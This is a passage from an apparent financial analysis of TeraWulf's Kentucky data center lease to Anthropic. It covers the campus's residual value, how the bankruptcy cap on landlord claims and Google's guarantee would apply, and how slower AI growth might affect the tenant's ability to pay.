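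The rest of the value comes from scarcity, which can disappear. In 2010 the data center company QTS paid $12 million for a bankrupt chipmaker's factory near Richmond, Virginia, with about 110 MW of power, or $0.11 million per megawatt. TeraWulf paid $0.63 million per megawatt for its 480 MW. The properties differ in many ways, and there were 16 years of inflation between the purchases, but buyers in 2010 didn't think a big grid connection was worth much.

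An unused connection can also cost money. CBRE reports that "take or pay" clauses, under which tenants pay for 60% to 85% of their reserved power even if they use less, are becoming common. If TeraWulf's power supplier has similar terms and Anthropic is no longer there to pay, TeraWulf could owe at least $126 million a year for an empty campus, or 60% of the illustrative $210 million electricity bill.

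### Reasons the value could be low

The campus is in Hawesville, a small town on the Ohio River. Location matters little to a company training AI models, but one that serves bank customers or runs hospital software often wants its computers near a large city. CBRE expects new demand to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 MW near users, and it warns that development in emerging markets depends on AI-training companies with short histories. TeraWulf could divide each Kentucky building, which has about 134 MW, among several tenants, but they would still be far from a large city like Chicago.

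The campus is also designed for one customer. Van Nieuwerburgh lists custom construction among the main risks to the value of these buildings as collateral, because converting them is expensive or impractical. The lease can make this worse, since a tenant that plans to leave in two years has little reason to replace an aging chiller. KBRA notes that when tenants take over operations and long-term investment under strict triple-net leases, the landlord's cash flow becomes steadier but the building's value after the lease ends becomes less certain.

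A new tenant would also probably sign for less than 20 years. In Phoenix the average lease term has lengthened to about seven years, according to Data Center Frontier. TeraWulf might have to find a third tenant before Anthropic's original term would have ended.

The most serious problem is that other landlords could be looking for tenants at the same time. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), also published by JLL, reports 66,000 MW under construction in North America, 77% of it in newer markets. That 77% is about 51,000 MW, more than 120 times the size of the Kentucky campus.

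JLL is reassured that tenants or owner-occupiers have already committed to 95% of the capacity under construction. This is good evidence that developers aren't building on speculation, but much weaker evidence about what happens if tenants fail, since Anthropic is itself one of the committed tenants. If companies gave back 5% of the 66,000 MW, they would add 3,300 MW to a market that had 148 MW available in its eight largest locations. JLL and CBRE earn fees from data center leasing. S&P Global, which doesn't, lists overbuilding and lower residual values among the industry's longer-term risks.

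### Putting a number on it

Suppose Anthropic leaves after five years, in 2033. Its rent for year six would have been about $820 million, or $170 per kilowatt per month. The table below shows the value of the remaining 15 years at a 7% discount rate, assuming that rent and TeraWulf's costs both rise 3% a year. Those costs start at $123 million and continue while the campus is empty. The refit costs are in 2026 prices.

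| Outcome | Time empty | New rent compared with Anthropic's | Refit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stays | None | Same | None | $7.6 billion |
| Shortage continues | 6 months | Same | $0.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Ordinary market | 18 months | 25% lower | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Glut | 3 years | 50% lower | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

Rent affects the campus's value most. In the ordinary market, a 25% cut removes about $2 billion, more than either the vacancy or the refit. The glut does so much damage because rent halves while costs stay the same. The $0.4 billion left in that case is close to what TeraWulf paid for an old smelter with a substation, and the company might then do better to sell the site than to refit it.

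CRA's data gives a rough check on the middle outcome. S&P's estimates of what data centers would fetch in a distressed sale averaged about half of their appraised value, or $9.4 million per megawatt. For 401 MW, that is $3.8 billion. This matches the middle outcome partly by luck, since most of those portfolios had many tenants and S&P calculated the values with a standard method rather than from actual sales. But the two figures suggest that a value somewhat below the cost of construction is a sensible starting point.

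### The telecom bust

Between 1996 and 2001, telecom companies buried far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. By common estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance capacity in the United States was in use when the boom ended. The wholesale price of internet traffic fell from about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000 to about $120 in 2003, according to William Norton, a co-founder of the data center company Equinix. That 82% fall is much worse than the glut in the table.

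The owners did even worse. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. Exodus, one of the largest data center operators, went bankrupt in September 2001. Cable & Wireless bought most of it for about $850 million, but in 2004 sold its American operations, including those data centers, to Savvis for $155 million.

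The fiber and the buildings eventually found users. Video streaming and cloud computing filled much of the network, and in 2011 CenturyLink bought Savvis for about $2.5 billion. Most of the people who made money were the second or third owners.

The comparison is partly unfair to Kentucky, because fiber companies built largely on speculation, while Anthropic signed for the whole campus before TeraWulf had built much of it. A 480 MW grid connection is also hard to duplicate, whereas unused fiber was plentiful.

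In other respects the AI boom could turn out worse than the telecom boom. Better equipment at the ends of each cable let the same fiber carry many times more traffic, which deepened the glut. Chips that produce ten times as much per megawatt could similarly worsen a glut of data centers if demand stopped growing. AI investment is also larger, at 2.8% of GDP for 2025 to 2032 by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, compared with 0.8% for telecom in its boom years. Unlike unused fiber, a data center also needs a new cooling plant after 20 years.

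### Enron's tower

The energy trader Enron was a bad tenant for a good building. Around 2000 it began building a second headquarters in downtown Houston, a 40-floor tower with large, heavily wired trading rooms. A financing company owned the tower, and Enron was to be the only tenant. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, before the building was finished. The tower had cost about $300 million, and a New York investor bought it in 2002 for $102 million.

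Chevron took over the tower within a few years and still uses it. The building was sound, but it came to market just as Enron's failure emptied a lot of other office space nearby and other energy traders were shrinking.

Large grid connections were scarce in 2026, which gives the Kentucky campus an advantage over Houston in 2002, where offices were plentiful. But an oil company could move into a failed trader's offices with modest changes, while nearly all the companies that could fill 401 MW of liquid-cooled halls are in the AI business, and whatever ruined Anthropic might well have hurt them too. Outside AI, the obvious users for that much electricity in rural Kentucky are bitcoin miners, who pay far lower rents, and aluminum smelters, though high electricity prices closed the last smelter at Hawesville.

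## Who loses what if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic stopped paying in the sixth year of the lease, TeraWulf would miss about $68 million of rent in the first month. It would still need about $52 million for that month's loan payment and running costs. A company of Anthropic's size seldom just stops paying, though. It usually tries to negotiate, and if that fails it files for bankruptcy, where federal law lets a tenant leave a lease early and limits what the landlord can claim for the lost rent. (After its listing, Anthropic was nowhere near this point in December 2026.)

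### From a missed payment to bankruptcy

Commercial leases usually give a tenant a few days after a written notice to make up missed rent. The length of this cure period in the Kentucky lease isn't public. If Anthropic still hasn't paid when the period ends, it is in default, and TeraWulf can demand payment from Google if the guarantee is in force for that building.

If Google has already been released, TeraWulf could end the leases and look for a new tenant, which makes sense if one is waiting. Otherwise it could keep the leases in place and sue for the rent as it falls due, or agree to a lower rent. It would have to decide quickly. Project lenders commonly require a reserve of about six months' debt payments, which here would be $250 million, and an empty campus would use that up in less than five months.

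The office company WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. It left some buildings and used the threat of leaving to get cheaper terms on others. By the time it emerged in June 2024, it had cut its future rent by about half.

If TeraWulf's project subsidiary then missed a bond payment, its own lenders could also act. Under the March bridge loan that TeraWulf disclosed, a missed payment, a broken covenant or a bankruptcy could have let the lenders demand the whole balance at once. The new bonds will almost certainly have similar terms.

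### Keeping or rejecting the lease

Anthropic would probably file under chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it rearranges its debts. The filing stops a landlord from evicting the tenant or ending its leases. Under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, the tenant can then either keep a lease and meet all its obligations ("assume" it) or hand back the building and owe damages ("reject" it). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) traced this rule to an older doctrine that let a bankrupt company's trustee refuse leases that were an economic burden.

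The tenant has 120 days to choose, and the court can add another 90 without the landlord's consent. Until it decides, the tenant must meet its lease obligations on time, under a provision quoted by SBLI, a bankruptcy law institute. According to Morrison Foerster's *Recent SDNY Bankruptcy Court Opinion Lowers Cap*, rent for this period is an administrative claim, which ranks ahead of ordinary debts. Rent for 210 days of year six would come to about $470 million. TeraWulf might therefore collect its rent more reliably just after a bankruptcy filing than just before one.

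To keep a lease in bankruptcy, Anthropic would have to make up the missed rent and give "adequate assurance" of future payment. Bankruptcy law would generally let it transfer the lease to another company even if the lease forbids it, but Anthropic would have to offer similar assurance about the new tenant. That requirement would give TeraWulf some protection against a weak replacement. In 2023, an appeals court upheld a decision undoing the transfer of a shopping center lease in the Sears bankruptcy for lack of adequate assurance, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2025). If Anthropic kept a lease but rejected it later in the same bankruptcy, up to two more years of rent would rank ahead of ordinary debts.

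Anthropic has a separate lease on each of the three buildings, so it could probably keep one lease and reject the other two, but it would have to keep or reject each lease as a whole.

TeraWulf's main problem is that Anthropic can decide whether to keep the leases after seeing market rents. In year six of the base case, Anthropic pays about $170 per kilowatt per month. If market rents were well above that, it would keep the leases or sell them to another company. If they had fallen far below $170, it would reject the leases, and TeraWulf would have to find a new tenant when that is hardest to do.

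### The cap on TeraWulf's claim

When a bankrupt tenant rejects a lease, the landlord's claim is normally unsecured. According to Law360's *Key Issues When Navigating A Tenant's Bankruptcy* (2024), such claims are paid only after secured debts, the costs of the bankruptcy and other priority debts, and often nothing is left for them.

Section 502(b)(6) of the U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests* also limits the landlord's claim. For lost future rent, the landlord can claim rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term (up to three years), whichever is greater. The landlord can also claim rent that was already overdue, so three missed months would add about $205 million.

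Fifteen percent of a new 20-year lease is exactly three years. The table shows how the cap falls as the Kentucky lease runs down, with the 15% measured by time.

| Anthropic fails | Rent still due | Period counted | Capped claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On opening day | $19.0 billion | 3 years | $2.2 billion |
| After 5 years | $15.2 billion | 2.25 years | $1.9 billion |
| After 10 years | $10.9 billion | 1.5 years | $1.4 billion |
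| After 15 years | $5.8 billion | 1 year | $1.1 billion |

Courts disagree about what the 15% measures. Under the time approach, the landlord counts the rent for the next 15% of the remaining term. Under the rent approach, it counts 15% of the total remaining rent, which gives a larger figure when rent rises every year. After year five of the Kentucky lease, the time approach gives $1.88 billion and the rent approach gives $2.29 billion.

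The rent approach was still the majority view in January 2024, and no federal appeals court had ruled on the question, according to Law360. But courts have been moving toward the time approach. In a dispute between the retailer Filene's Basement and a former landlord, Delaware bankruptcy judge Kevin Carey held that the 15% measures time, because a limit of "three years" makes little sense when applied to a sum of money (Fox Rothschild, 2015). Mary Kay Vyskocil, a federal district judge in New York, agreed in the *Cortlandt* case in March 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. National Law Review's *Understanding the Statutory Cap on Landlord Claims for Rejected Leases in Bankruptcy* (2025) describes the same shift elsewhere. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and could file there, so $1.9 billion is the better estimate.

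The cap only limits the landlord's claim, so the landlord still has to prove its loss. American Inns of Court's *It's the Leased You Can Do* explains that the court calculates the actual damages under ordinary law, then compares them with the cap. The rent due after year five is worth about $8.5 billion, discounted at 7.75%. If a new tenant moved in at once and paid 80% of Anthropic's rent, TeraWulf would lose about $1.7 billion, and the cap wouldn't reduce its claim. If the new tenant paid 60%, TeraWulf would lose $3.4 billion but could claim only $1.9 billion.

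Congress had reasons for limiting landlords' claims. Until 1934, landlords couldn't claim lost future rent in bankruptcy because courts considered the damages too uncertain. A landlord also gets its building back, along with any rise in its value. Vyskocil added that an unlimited claim could leave other unsecured creditors with nothing. These arguments apply better to a shop that someone else can rent next year than to a campus designed for one AI company, but the Code has no exception for buildings that are hard to re-let.

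The cap doesn't apply to financing leases, which are loans in the form of a lease. The "tenant" effectively buys the building, and the rent repays the price. A court would look at the economics and ignore the label, and a triple-net lease would count somewhat in favor of calling the Kentucky deal a loan. But the cap probably applies, because TeraWulf gets the campus back in the late 2040s and neither company has disclosed an option for Anthropic to buy it cheaply.

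The bankruptcy cap on landlords' claims doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's other large creditors. A cloud company with a take-or-pay contract, or the owner of leased chips, could claim its full damages, because those contracts aren't leases of real property. TeraWulf would have to share the available money with these creditors, and the cap would have cut its own claim from $3.4 billion to $1.9 billion.

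A large security deposit would help TeraWulf, but it wouldn't let the company recover more than the cap. Courts deduct the deposit from the capped claim, and the National Law Review notes that a landlord must return any excess. Courts often treat a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay on demand) the same way if it replaces a deposit. If unsecured creditors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, a deposit of one year's rent would raise TeraWulf's recovery from about $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has posted a deposit.

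### Whether the cap protects Google

Courts have generally held that the cap doesn't limit a guarantor that is not itself bankrupt. If it did, Google's promise would be worth much less. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth writes that the landlord can pursue such a guarantor outside the bankruptcy, and Nassau Lawyer's *Escaping Burdensome Real Estate Leases* (2023) quotes a 1990 appeals ruling that the tenant's rejection of a lease doesn't alter the guarantor's liability.

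A department store lease in Glen Burnie, Maryland, is a close precedent. The tenant, Caldor, rejected the lease in bankruptcy in 1999. May Department Stores had inherited the lease guarantee by buying the company that signed it, and had since sold Caldor. May argued that the landlord had ended its right to further rent by filing a capped claim against Caldor. The appeals court rejected that argument in *Cromwell Field Associates, LLP v. May Department Stores Co* (Boyle, 2001), so the guarantee remained enforceable for the remaining 12 years of the lease.

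However, May didn't have to pay 12 years of rent at once. The court ordered it to pay $88,759.66 for two missed months, and the landlord would have to show a new failure to pay before collecting more. A guarantee that works this way would give bondholders in the Kentucky deal rent over time. That would help if the debt were also due in installments, but it wouldn't provide $4 billion at once when a bond matures.

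The protection a guarantee offers also depends on its wording. In *605 Fifth Prop. Owner, LLC v. Abasic, S.A.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit enforced a parent company's guarantee even though bankruptcy had discharged its subsidiary's lease debts. The parent had promised to pay "unconditionally and irrevocably" and had given up nearly every defense. That order doesn't bind other courts, and Google's agreement may be less sweeping because it gives Google a choice of how to respond.

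If the guarantor goes bankrupt as well, most courts do apply the cap. In *Cortlandt*, for example, the landlord claimed $44.4 million from a department store chain's bankrupt owner, which had guaranteed an affiliate's lease. Jones Day (2024) lists two older decisions, from Georgia and Texas, that refused to protect even a bankrupt guarantor. This concern is remote with Google as the guarantor.

A guarantor that pays can try to recover its money from the tenant. Under section 502(e), though, Google would have no better claim against Anthropic than TeraWulf had, and Google would have to wait until TeraWulf had been paid in full. If Google paid $5 billion of rent, the cap would limit its claim against Anthropic to about $1.9 billion, which would protect Anthropic's other creditors at Google's expense.

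### An illustration: failure after year five

As an illustration, suppose Anthropic fails at the end of year five, in about 2033, with $15.2 billion of rent still due. Suppose also that TeraWulf borrowed $5 billion for 20 years at 7.75% and has made five equal annual payments. It would still owe $4.34 billion. The actual bonds will probably mature sooner, and refinancing them would change this figure.

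Anthropic would have paid $820 million in rent for year six. If a new tenant pays 60% of that, or $492 million, and TeraWulf's running costs stay at $123 million, TeraWulf would have $369 million left to cover $500 million of debt payments. The table gives the results for other rents.

| New rent compared with Anthropic's | Left after costs | Debt service coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $697 million | 1.39 |
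| 90% | $615 million | 1.23 |
| 80% | $533 million | 1.07 |
| 76% | $500 million | 1.00 |
| 60% | $369 million | 0.74 |
| 50% | $287 million | 0.57 |

TeraWulf can cover its debt only if it collects at least about 76% of the current rent, whether from a new tenant or from Anthropic under a renegotiated lease. If it expected anyone else to pay only 60% of the current rent, it should accept 80% from Anthropic, and Anthropic's lawyers would know that.

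At 60%, the project would be $131 million short in the first year. If the new rent and the costs both rose 3% a year, the shortfall would last 11 years and total about $770 million. Lenders could therefore recover most of their money by waiting, but bondholders who want to sell don't have that option.

**Without Google's guarantee.** Suppose Anthropic earns the credit rating that releases Google from its guarantee, but its finances later decline and it stops paying. Suppose also that the campus is empty for a year, a refit costs $0.4 billion, and Anthropic's unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar. That is below the average of roughly 40% for unsecured bonds because a failed AI company may have less to sell than most. Future income is discounted at 7.75%, the interest rate on the debt.

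| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt outstanding | $4.34 billion |
| Value of the campus after the refit | $2.96 billion |
| Recovered on the $1.88 billion capped claim | $0.56 billion |
| Bondholders' loss | $0.82 billion |

The bondholders would lose about 19% of what they are owed, after receiving money from Anthropic's bankruptcy. They would get this money because their security normally includes the subsidiary's claims as well as its buildings. If Anthropic's creditors got nothing, the bondholders' loss would rise to $1.38 billion, or 32%.

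The next tenant's rent matters more to the bondholders than the bankruptcy payout. Each additional 10% of the old rent that the next tenant pays is worth about $770 million to them, while an extra ten cents on the dollar from Anthropic is worth only $190 million. If the next tenant paid 70% of the old rent, the bondholders would come close to breaking even. The choice between the time and rent approaches, which many judges have considered, makes a difference of only about $120 million here.

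TeraWulf loses money before the bondholders do, and it keeps nothing unless the campus and the claim together bring in more than $4.34 billion. It could already have recovered part of its $1 billion investment, though. Over the first five years, the rent exceeds costs and debt payments by about $690 million, and TeraWulf could have withdrawn most of that if its lenders allowed it. Its larger loss is the roughly $5.5 billion, before discounting, that it expected to earn over the next 15 years.

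In this scenario, Google's guarantee still applies because Anthropic never earned the rating. If the termination fee equals the outstanding debt and Google pays it, the bondholders get their $4.34 billion, and Google gets the landlord company, including its campus and its claim against Anthropic. Google then loses $0.82 billion, the same amount the bondholders would have lost without the guarantee.

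If Google instead takes over the lease and sublets the campus on the same terms, it has to pay Anthropic's full rent for 15 years. It loses about $3.7 billion in present value, even if it recovers as much from Anthropic's bankruptcy as the landlord would have.

| | No guarantee | Google pays the fee | Google takes over the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Loses the campus | Loses the campus | Keeps the campus and the full rent |
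| Bondholders | Lose $0.8 billion | Lose nothing | Lose nothing |
| Google | Loses nothing | Loses $0.8 billion | Loses $3.7 billion |

In this example, Google would much rather pay the fee, if the agreement allows it. TeraWulf's shareholders would then lose the campus whether Google was bound or not. For them, the size of the fee and the conditions for paying it are therefore probably the most valuable unpublished terms in the deal. A higher fee would leave something for TeraWulf, and strict conditions might force Google to take the lease. Google might want the campus for itself, which would reduce its loss in either case.

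If Anthropic stops paying, TeraWulf's equity absorbs losses first, then the project bondholders do. Where Google is bound, it bears the losses that would otherwise fall on the bondholders, who lose money only if Google's obligation is capped too low to cover those losses.

### Project debt and TeraWulf's other debt

The Kentucky project's bondholders have first claim on one campus. Buyers of TeraWulf's convertible notes have lent to the parent company, which mainly owns shares in its project subsidiaries. These notes include $1.025 billion of zero-interest notes due in 2032, according to 智东西. If a project fails, its own lenders are repaid first and the parent's noteholders get only what is left, which is nothing in the illustration.

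They still have the parent's other assets, including its interest in Lake Mariner. That project has a separate borrower, WULF Compute, with its own bonds. TeraWulf has to give those bondholders a reconciliation separating WULF Compute's accounts from the rest of the group's, so they can see what supports their debt. A default in Kentucky shouldn't by itself let the Kentucky project's lenders take anything at Lake Mariner.

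The separation between TeraWulf and its Kentucky project has weak points. Convertible notes often have a cross-default clause, which lets their holders demand repayment if the company defaults on another large debt. TeraWulf's notes may exempt project debt, but this is worth checking. Lenders may also have asked TeraWulf to promise to finish the Kentucky campus, which would expose the whole company during construction. Anthropic also uses part of Lake Mariner, so if Anthropic failed, TeraWulf's income from both sites could fall.

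A parent company can also pull healthy projects into its own bankruptcy. In April 2009 the mall owner General Growth Properties filed along with more than 150 of its property companies, some of which were still paying their mortgages. Lenders objected that they had lent to separate companies to avoid this. A New York judge let the cases continue, but the lenders kept their claims on the individual malls. The Kentucky project's bondholders could similarly keep their security but have to wait a long time to use it.

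### If the landlord fails

TeraWulf's subsidiary could also go bankrupt while Anthropic was paying on time, if it ran out of money for construction or could not refinance the bonds. Under Section 365, if a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease after its term has started, the tenant can stay for the rest of the term, including any renewals, and deduct from the rent the cost of services the landlord stops providing.

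Anthropic would have no right to stay in a building whose lease term hadn't started. If the subsidiary failed in early 2028 with one building open and two unfinished, Anthropic could stay in the first but would have only a claim for damages over the other two. That claim might be worth little, because the bondholders would be paid first from the subsidiary's assets.

Foreclosure is a separate danger because a lender whose mortgage ranks ahead of a lease can sometimes remove the tenant when it takes the building. Large tenants usually get the lender to sign a non-disturbance agreement, which lets them stay as long as they pay. Anthropic presumably insisted on one, and bondholders would have little reason to evict the only company paying them.

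For that reason, a failed refinancing would probably do less damage than a tenant default. If Anthropic were still paying in year six, the project would have $697 million left after costs. If investors refused to replace the bonds, the existing holders could extend them at a higher rate and take most of the cash that would have gone to TeraWulf. The holders would then be repaid later than planned, but probably in full.

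The table sets out who would bear the loss in each case. "Parent noteholders" are the holders of TeraWulf's convertible notes.

| | Late construction | Anthropic defaults during the guarantee | Anthropic defaults after it | Refinancing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf's shareholders | Pay extra interest and any overruns the builder doesn't cover | Lose the campus if Google pays only enough to clear the debt; keep it if Google takes the lease | Lose the campus if the new rent is too low | Lose most of the cash from the project, and possibly the campus |
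| Project bondholders | Lose if the money runs out, or if Anthropic can cancel | Protected, up to any limit on the guarantee | Lose whatever the campus and the capped claim don't repay | Probably repaid late |
| Parent noteholders | Exposed if the parent has to put in more money | Lose support from Kentucky if Google takes the campus | Lose support from Kentucky | Lose support from Kentucky for years |
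| Google | Owes nothing on unfinished buildings | Pays the rent or the fee | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Anthropic | Waits for capacity, perhaps with compensation | Loses the halls if Google takes over | Can keep or reject each lease in bankruptcy | Should keep the halls if it keeps paying |

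## Would slower AI growth break the lease?

Nová ended her July article on the Kentucky lease with a warning from unnamed analysts. They argued that long investments like this one assume the AI market will keep growing, and that some billion-dollar projects could come under heavy financial pressure if investors lost interest or AI development slowed. The warning is hard to dispute, since most 20-year projects would suffer if their industry grew less than expected, but it leaves out how a slowdown would affect the landlord in Hawesville.

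### Stronger versions of the warning

Constellation Research also thought 20 years was a long commitment for such a fast-moving technology, and it worried about competition. In July it expected Meta to start selling cloud computing, and it named TeraWulf as one of the companies that could suffer most. The extra supply would lower rents, as weak demand would.

Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay based on usage. That revenue can fall suddenly, while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed for years. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that it might have to cut token prices.

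Early in 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI company has to order data centers a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. If he expected revenue to grow tenfold every year and ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027, but revenue came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." He said he had ordered less computing than tenfold growth would require.

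So far he has erred on the cautious side. Annualized revenue rose from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion by the end of October, more than the roughly $68 billion that growth at a tenfold annual rate would have produced.

TeraWulf's critics have focused on its buildings, and in October some analysts called its unfinished data centers stranded assets, meaning that they would never earn back their cost. *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears* (Moadel, 2026) reports Prager's reply that most critics had the order of construction backwards. He has a point about Kentucky, where TeraWulf signed a tenant four months before the full construction contract. But a signed tenant protects the landlord only if it can pay, and the critics' main worry about Anthropic was that it might not be able to.

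### The argument in steps

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. AI growth slows.
2. Anthropic's revenue falls short of its fixed commitments.
3. Anthropic can't raise new money to cover the gap.
4. It can't pass its unused capacity on to anyone else.
5. It therefore stops paying rent, and the developer fails.

Growth will almost certainly slow at some point in 20 years, and at Anthropic it already has. Quarterly revenue rose about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that the run rate, which extends recent sales to a full year, rose another 14% in October. Anthropic itself warned that this growth would slow, possibly sharply. (It multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year of subscriptions, so one busy month can inflate the figure.)

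It is harder to tell how much of a slowdown Anthropic could withstand. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above its recent revenue of $68 billion a year, so it needs growth or a lot of cash.

Anthropic has the cash. The table starts with the roughly $264 billion of cash and credit it had after its share sales. The table assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts, raises no more money, and keeps its other costs at about $4.6 billion a quarter, roughly the third-quarter level excluding stock-based pay and donations.

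| Change in revenue each year | Total revenue through 2030 | Money at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | $186 billion | $80 billion short |
| Falls 10% | $232 billion | $34 billion short |
| No change | $288 billion | $22 billion left |
| Grows 10% | $355 billion | $89 billion left |
| Grows 20% | $435 billion | $169 billion left |

Slower growth alone would not make Anthropic run out of money before 2031. Its revenue would have to shrink by more than about 4% a year. This is better than the headline figure of $900.9 billion suggests, but it depends heavily on the assumption about new contracts. Anthropic has been signing them constantly, and if growth fell short of its expectations, it would have signed several more before it noticed.

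After 2030, Anthropic's existing commitments average only about $30 billion a year, less than half of its current revenue. So if these contracts cause the company to fail, it will probably happen in the first few years of the Kentucky lease, when Google's guarantee would probably still cover any finished building.

### Raising more money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, shows how quickly investors can become choosy. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% on the second, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. But at the end of November its revenue run rate was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

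OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its valuation. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate, so even OpenAI wasn't close to running out of cash.

In the same few weeks, Anthropic completed a record share sale, and on December 4 its shares were 45% above the sale price. Investors were therefore much more willing to fund the growing company than the one that wasn't growing. This weakens the optimistic case. Anthropic could easily raise money in late 2026 because it was growing and didn't need any. If slower growth left it short of money, it would no longer have the growth that attracted those investors.

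Slower AI growth may hurt the developers before it hurts Anthropic. When the report about OpenAI came out, Anthropic's shares barely moved, but CoreWeave's fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also had a difficult Senate hearing the day before. TeraWulf was about to ask investors for $5 billion. With three unfinished buildings, it needed to raise money at a particular time, while Anthropic had $264 billion and could wait.

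### Passing the capacity on

An AI company with too much computing capacity can sell the excess to a competitor that needs it. SpaceX, which owns an AI business that competes with Anthropic, rents capacity in two data center clusters to Anthropic under an agreement that runs through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Whether Anthropic could pass the capacity on to another company would depend on why growth slowed, a distinction missing from the general warning. If Anthropic lost its customers to Google, then Google or one of its suppliers might want the Kentucky campus. But if customers everywhere used less AI, every company would be trying to get rid of capacity at once, as telecom companies were in 2002, and no growing company would be left to take Anthropic's.

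### From a cash shortage to a default

The Kentucky rent is too small to ruin Anthropic. In the base case, the first year's rent is about 0.6% of the average annual amount Anthropic must pay in the late 2020s. A company short of cash would first end contracts it can exit, keep old chips longer or hire fewer researchers. Giving up a powered building would save relatively little and might leave the company with nowhere to run its remaining chips.

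TeraWulf can do little to prevent a default, because other contracts could push Anthropic into bankruptcy even if the Kentucky leases were affordable. The bankruptcy court would then handle the leases along with Anthropic's other obligations.

The five-step argument also assumes that trouble starts with the tenant, so it leaves out the case where bond investors stop lending and TeraWulf fails while Anthropic is healthy.

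### What kind of slowdown?

People use "AI slows down" for at least six different events, and they affect a finished campus in different ways.

| Event | Demand for a finished campus | Anthropic's ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve more slowly | Falls as companies train less, unless customers keep using more | Weaker if cheaper rivals catch up |
| Revenue grows more slowly | Rises more slowly; falls only if use shrinks | Weaker, but adequate for years |
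| Each task needs less computing | Rises if use grows faster than efficiency; otherwise falls | Better, unless prices fall as fast as costs |
| Investors stop funding AI | Falls at first, then may recover as construction stops | Weaker once its cash runs low |
| Anthropic loses customers to a rival | Little changed, because the rival needs capacity | Much weaker |
| Companies pause training or releases | Little changed in a short pause; could fall in a long one | Depends on whether rivals pause too |

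Slower improvement in the models, which is what most people mean by a slowdown, would have mixed effects. Training ever larger models would become harder to justify, which would free a lot of capacity. Customers would also lose less by switching to cheaper models. But if chips stopped improving too, Anthropic could keep each set longer and spend less on chips, which would otherwise cost it more than twice as much as the Kentucky rent over 20 years.

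If developers could no longer raise money, unfinished campuses would suffer much more than finished ones. Some of the 66,000 MW of capacity under construction in North America would never open, and the remaining campuses would face less competition. The Kentucky campus would be among the more vulnerable until it is finished, which won't happen before 2028.

OpenAI's stall looks mostly like a loss of market share. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, and Google's latest model was gaining users. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's showed no net increase over October and November combined. A shift in market share isn't evidence that demand for computing has stopped growing. However, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's existing customers hadn't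 increased their spending, which is a sign of more general weakness.

The distinction should only partly reassure TeraWulf's lenders, because they are about to lend against one company's rent rather than to the AI industry as a whole. OpenAI grew nearly 50% in one quarter, then not at all over the next two months after one disappointing model. A similar stall at Anthropic is easier to imagine than an industry-wide slump, but it would do less damage to the bondholders because another tenant would probably want the building.

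### Cheaper computing

Anthropic's cost of serving customers has fallen quickly relative to its revenue. Kahn reports that serving tokens cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%. The cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents. Some of that drop came from better chips and software, and some may have come from customers buying more expensive models, so it doesn't measure how much the cost of a given task fell.

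Data center use can grow even as each task gets cheaper. Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled as its tasks became cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the same thing about coal in 1865. Britain burned more coal after steam engines began using less of it per job, because steam power became affordable for many more jobs.

Whether this happens with AI depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If the computing needed for a task falls by a factor of k, prices fall in proportion, and the price elasticity of demand is e, then:

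Total computing afterward = total computing before × k^(e − 1)

Suppose each task needs a tenth as much computing and costs a tenth as much. If e, the price elasticity of demand, is 1.2, customers run about 16 times as many tasks, and total computing rises 58%. If e is 0.8, they run about six times as many, and total computing falls 37%. A fairly small difference in how customers respond to lower prices therefore determines whether a landlord faces a shortage or a glut.

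Nobody knows what the elasticity of demand will be in the 2030s. Recent growth suggests it has been above 1, but models improved as costs fell, so much of the growth may have come from better quality. The worst case for the Kentucky lease would be if models stopped improving while efficiency kept rising, because lower prices alone would then have to attract all of the additional use.

Efficiency also helps a tenant with a fixed rent, because more output from the same 401 MW spreads the rent over more sales. But competition can cancel that benefit by lowering prices. If every company's costs and prices fall by 90%, Anthropic has to sell ten times as much to cover the same rent.

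### Pauses in training and release

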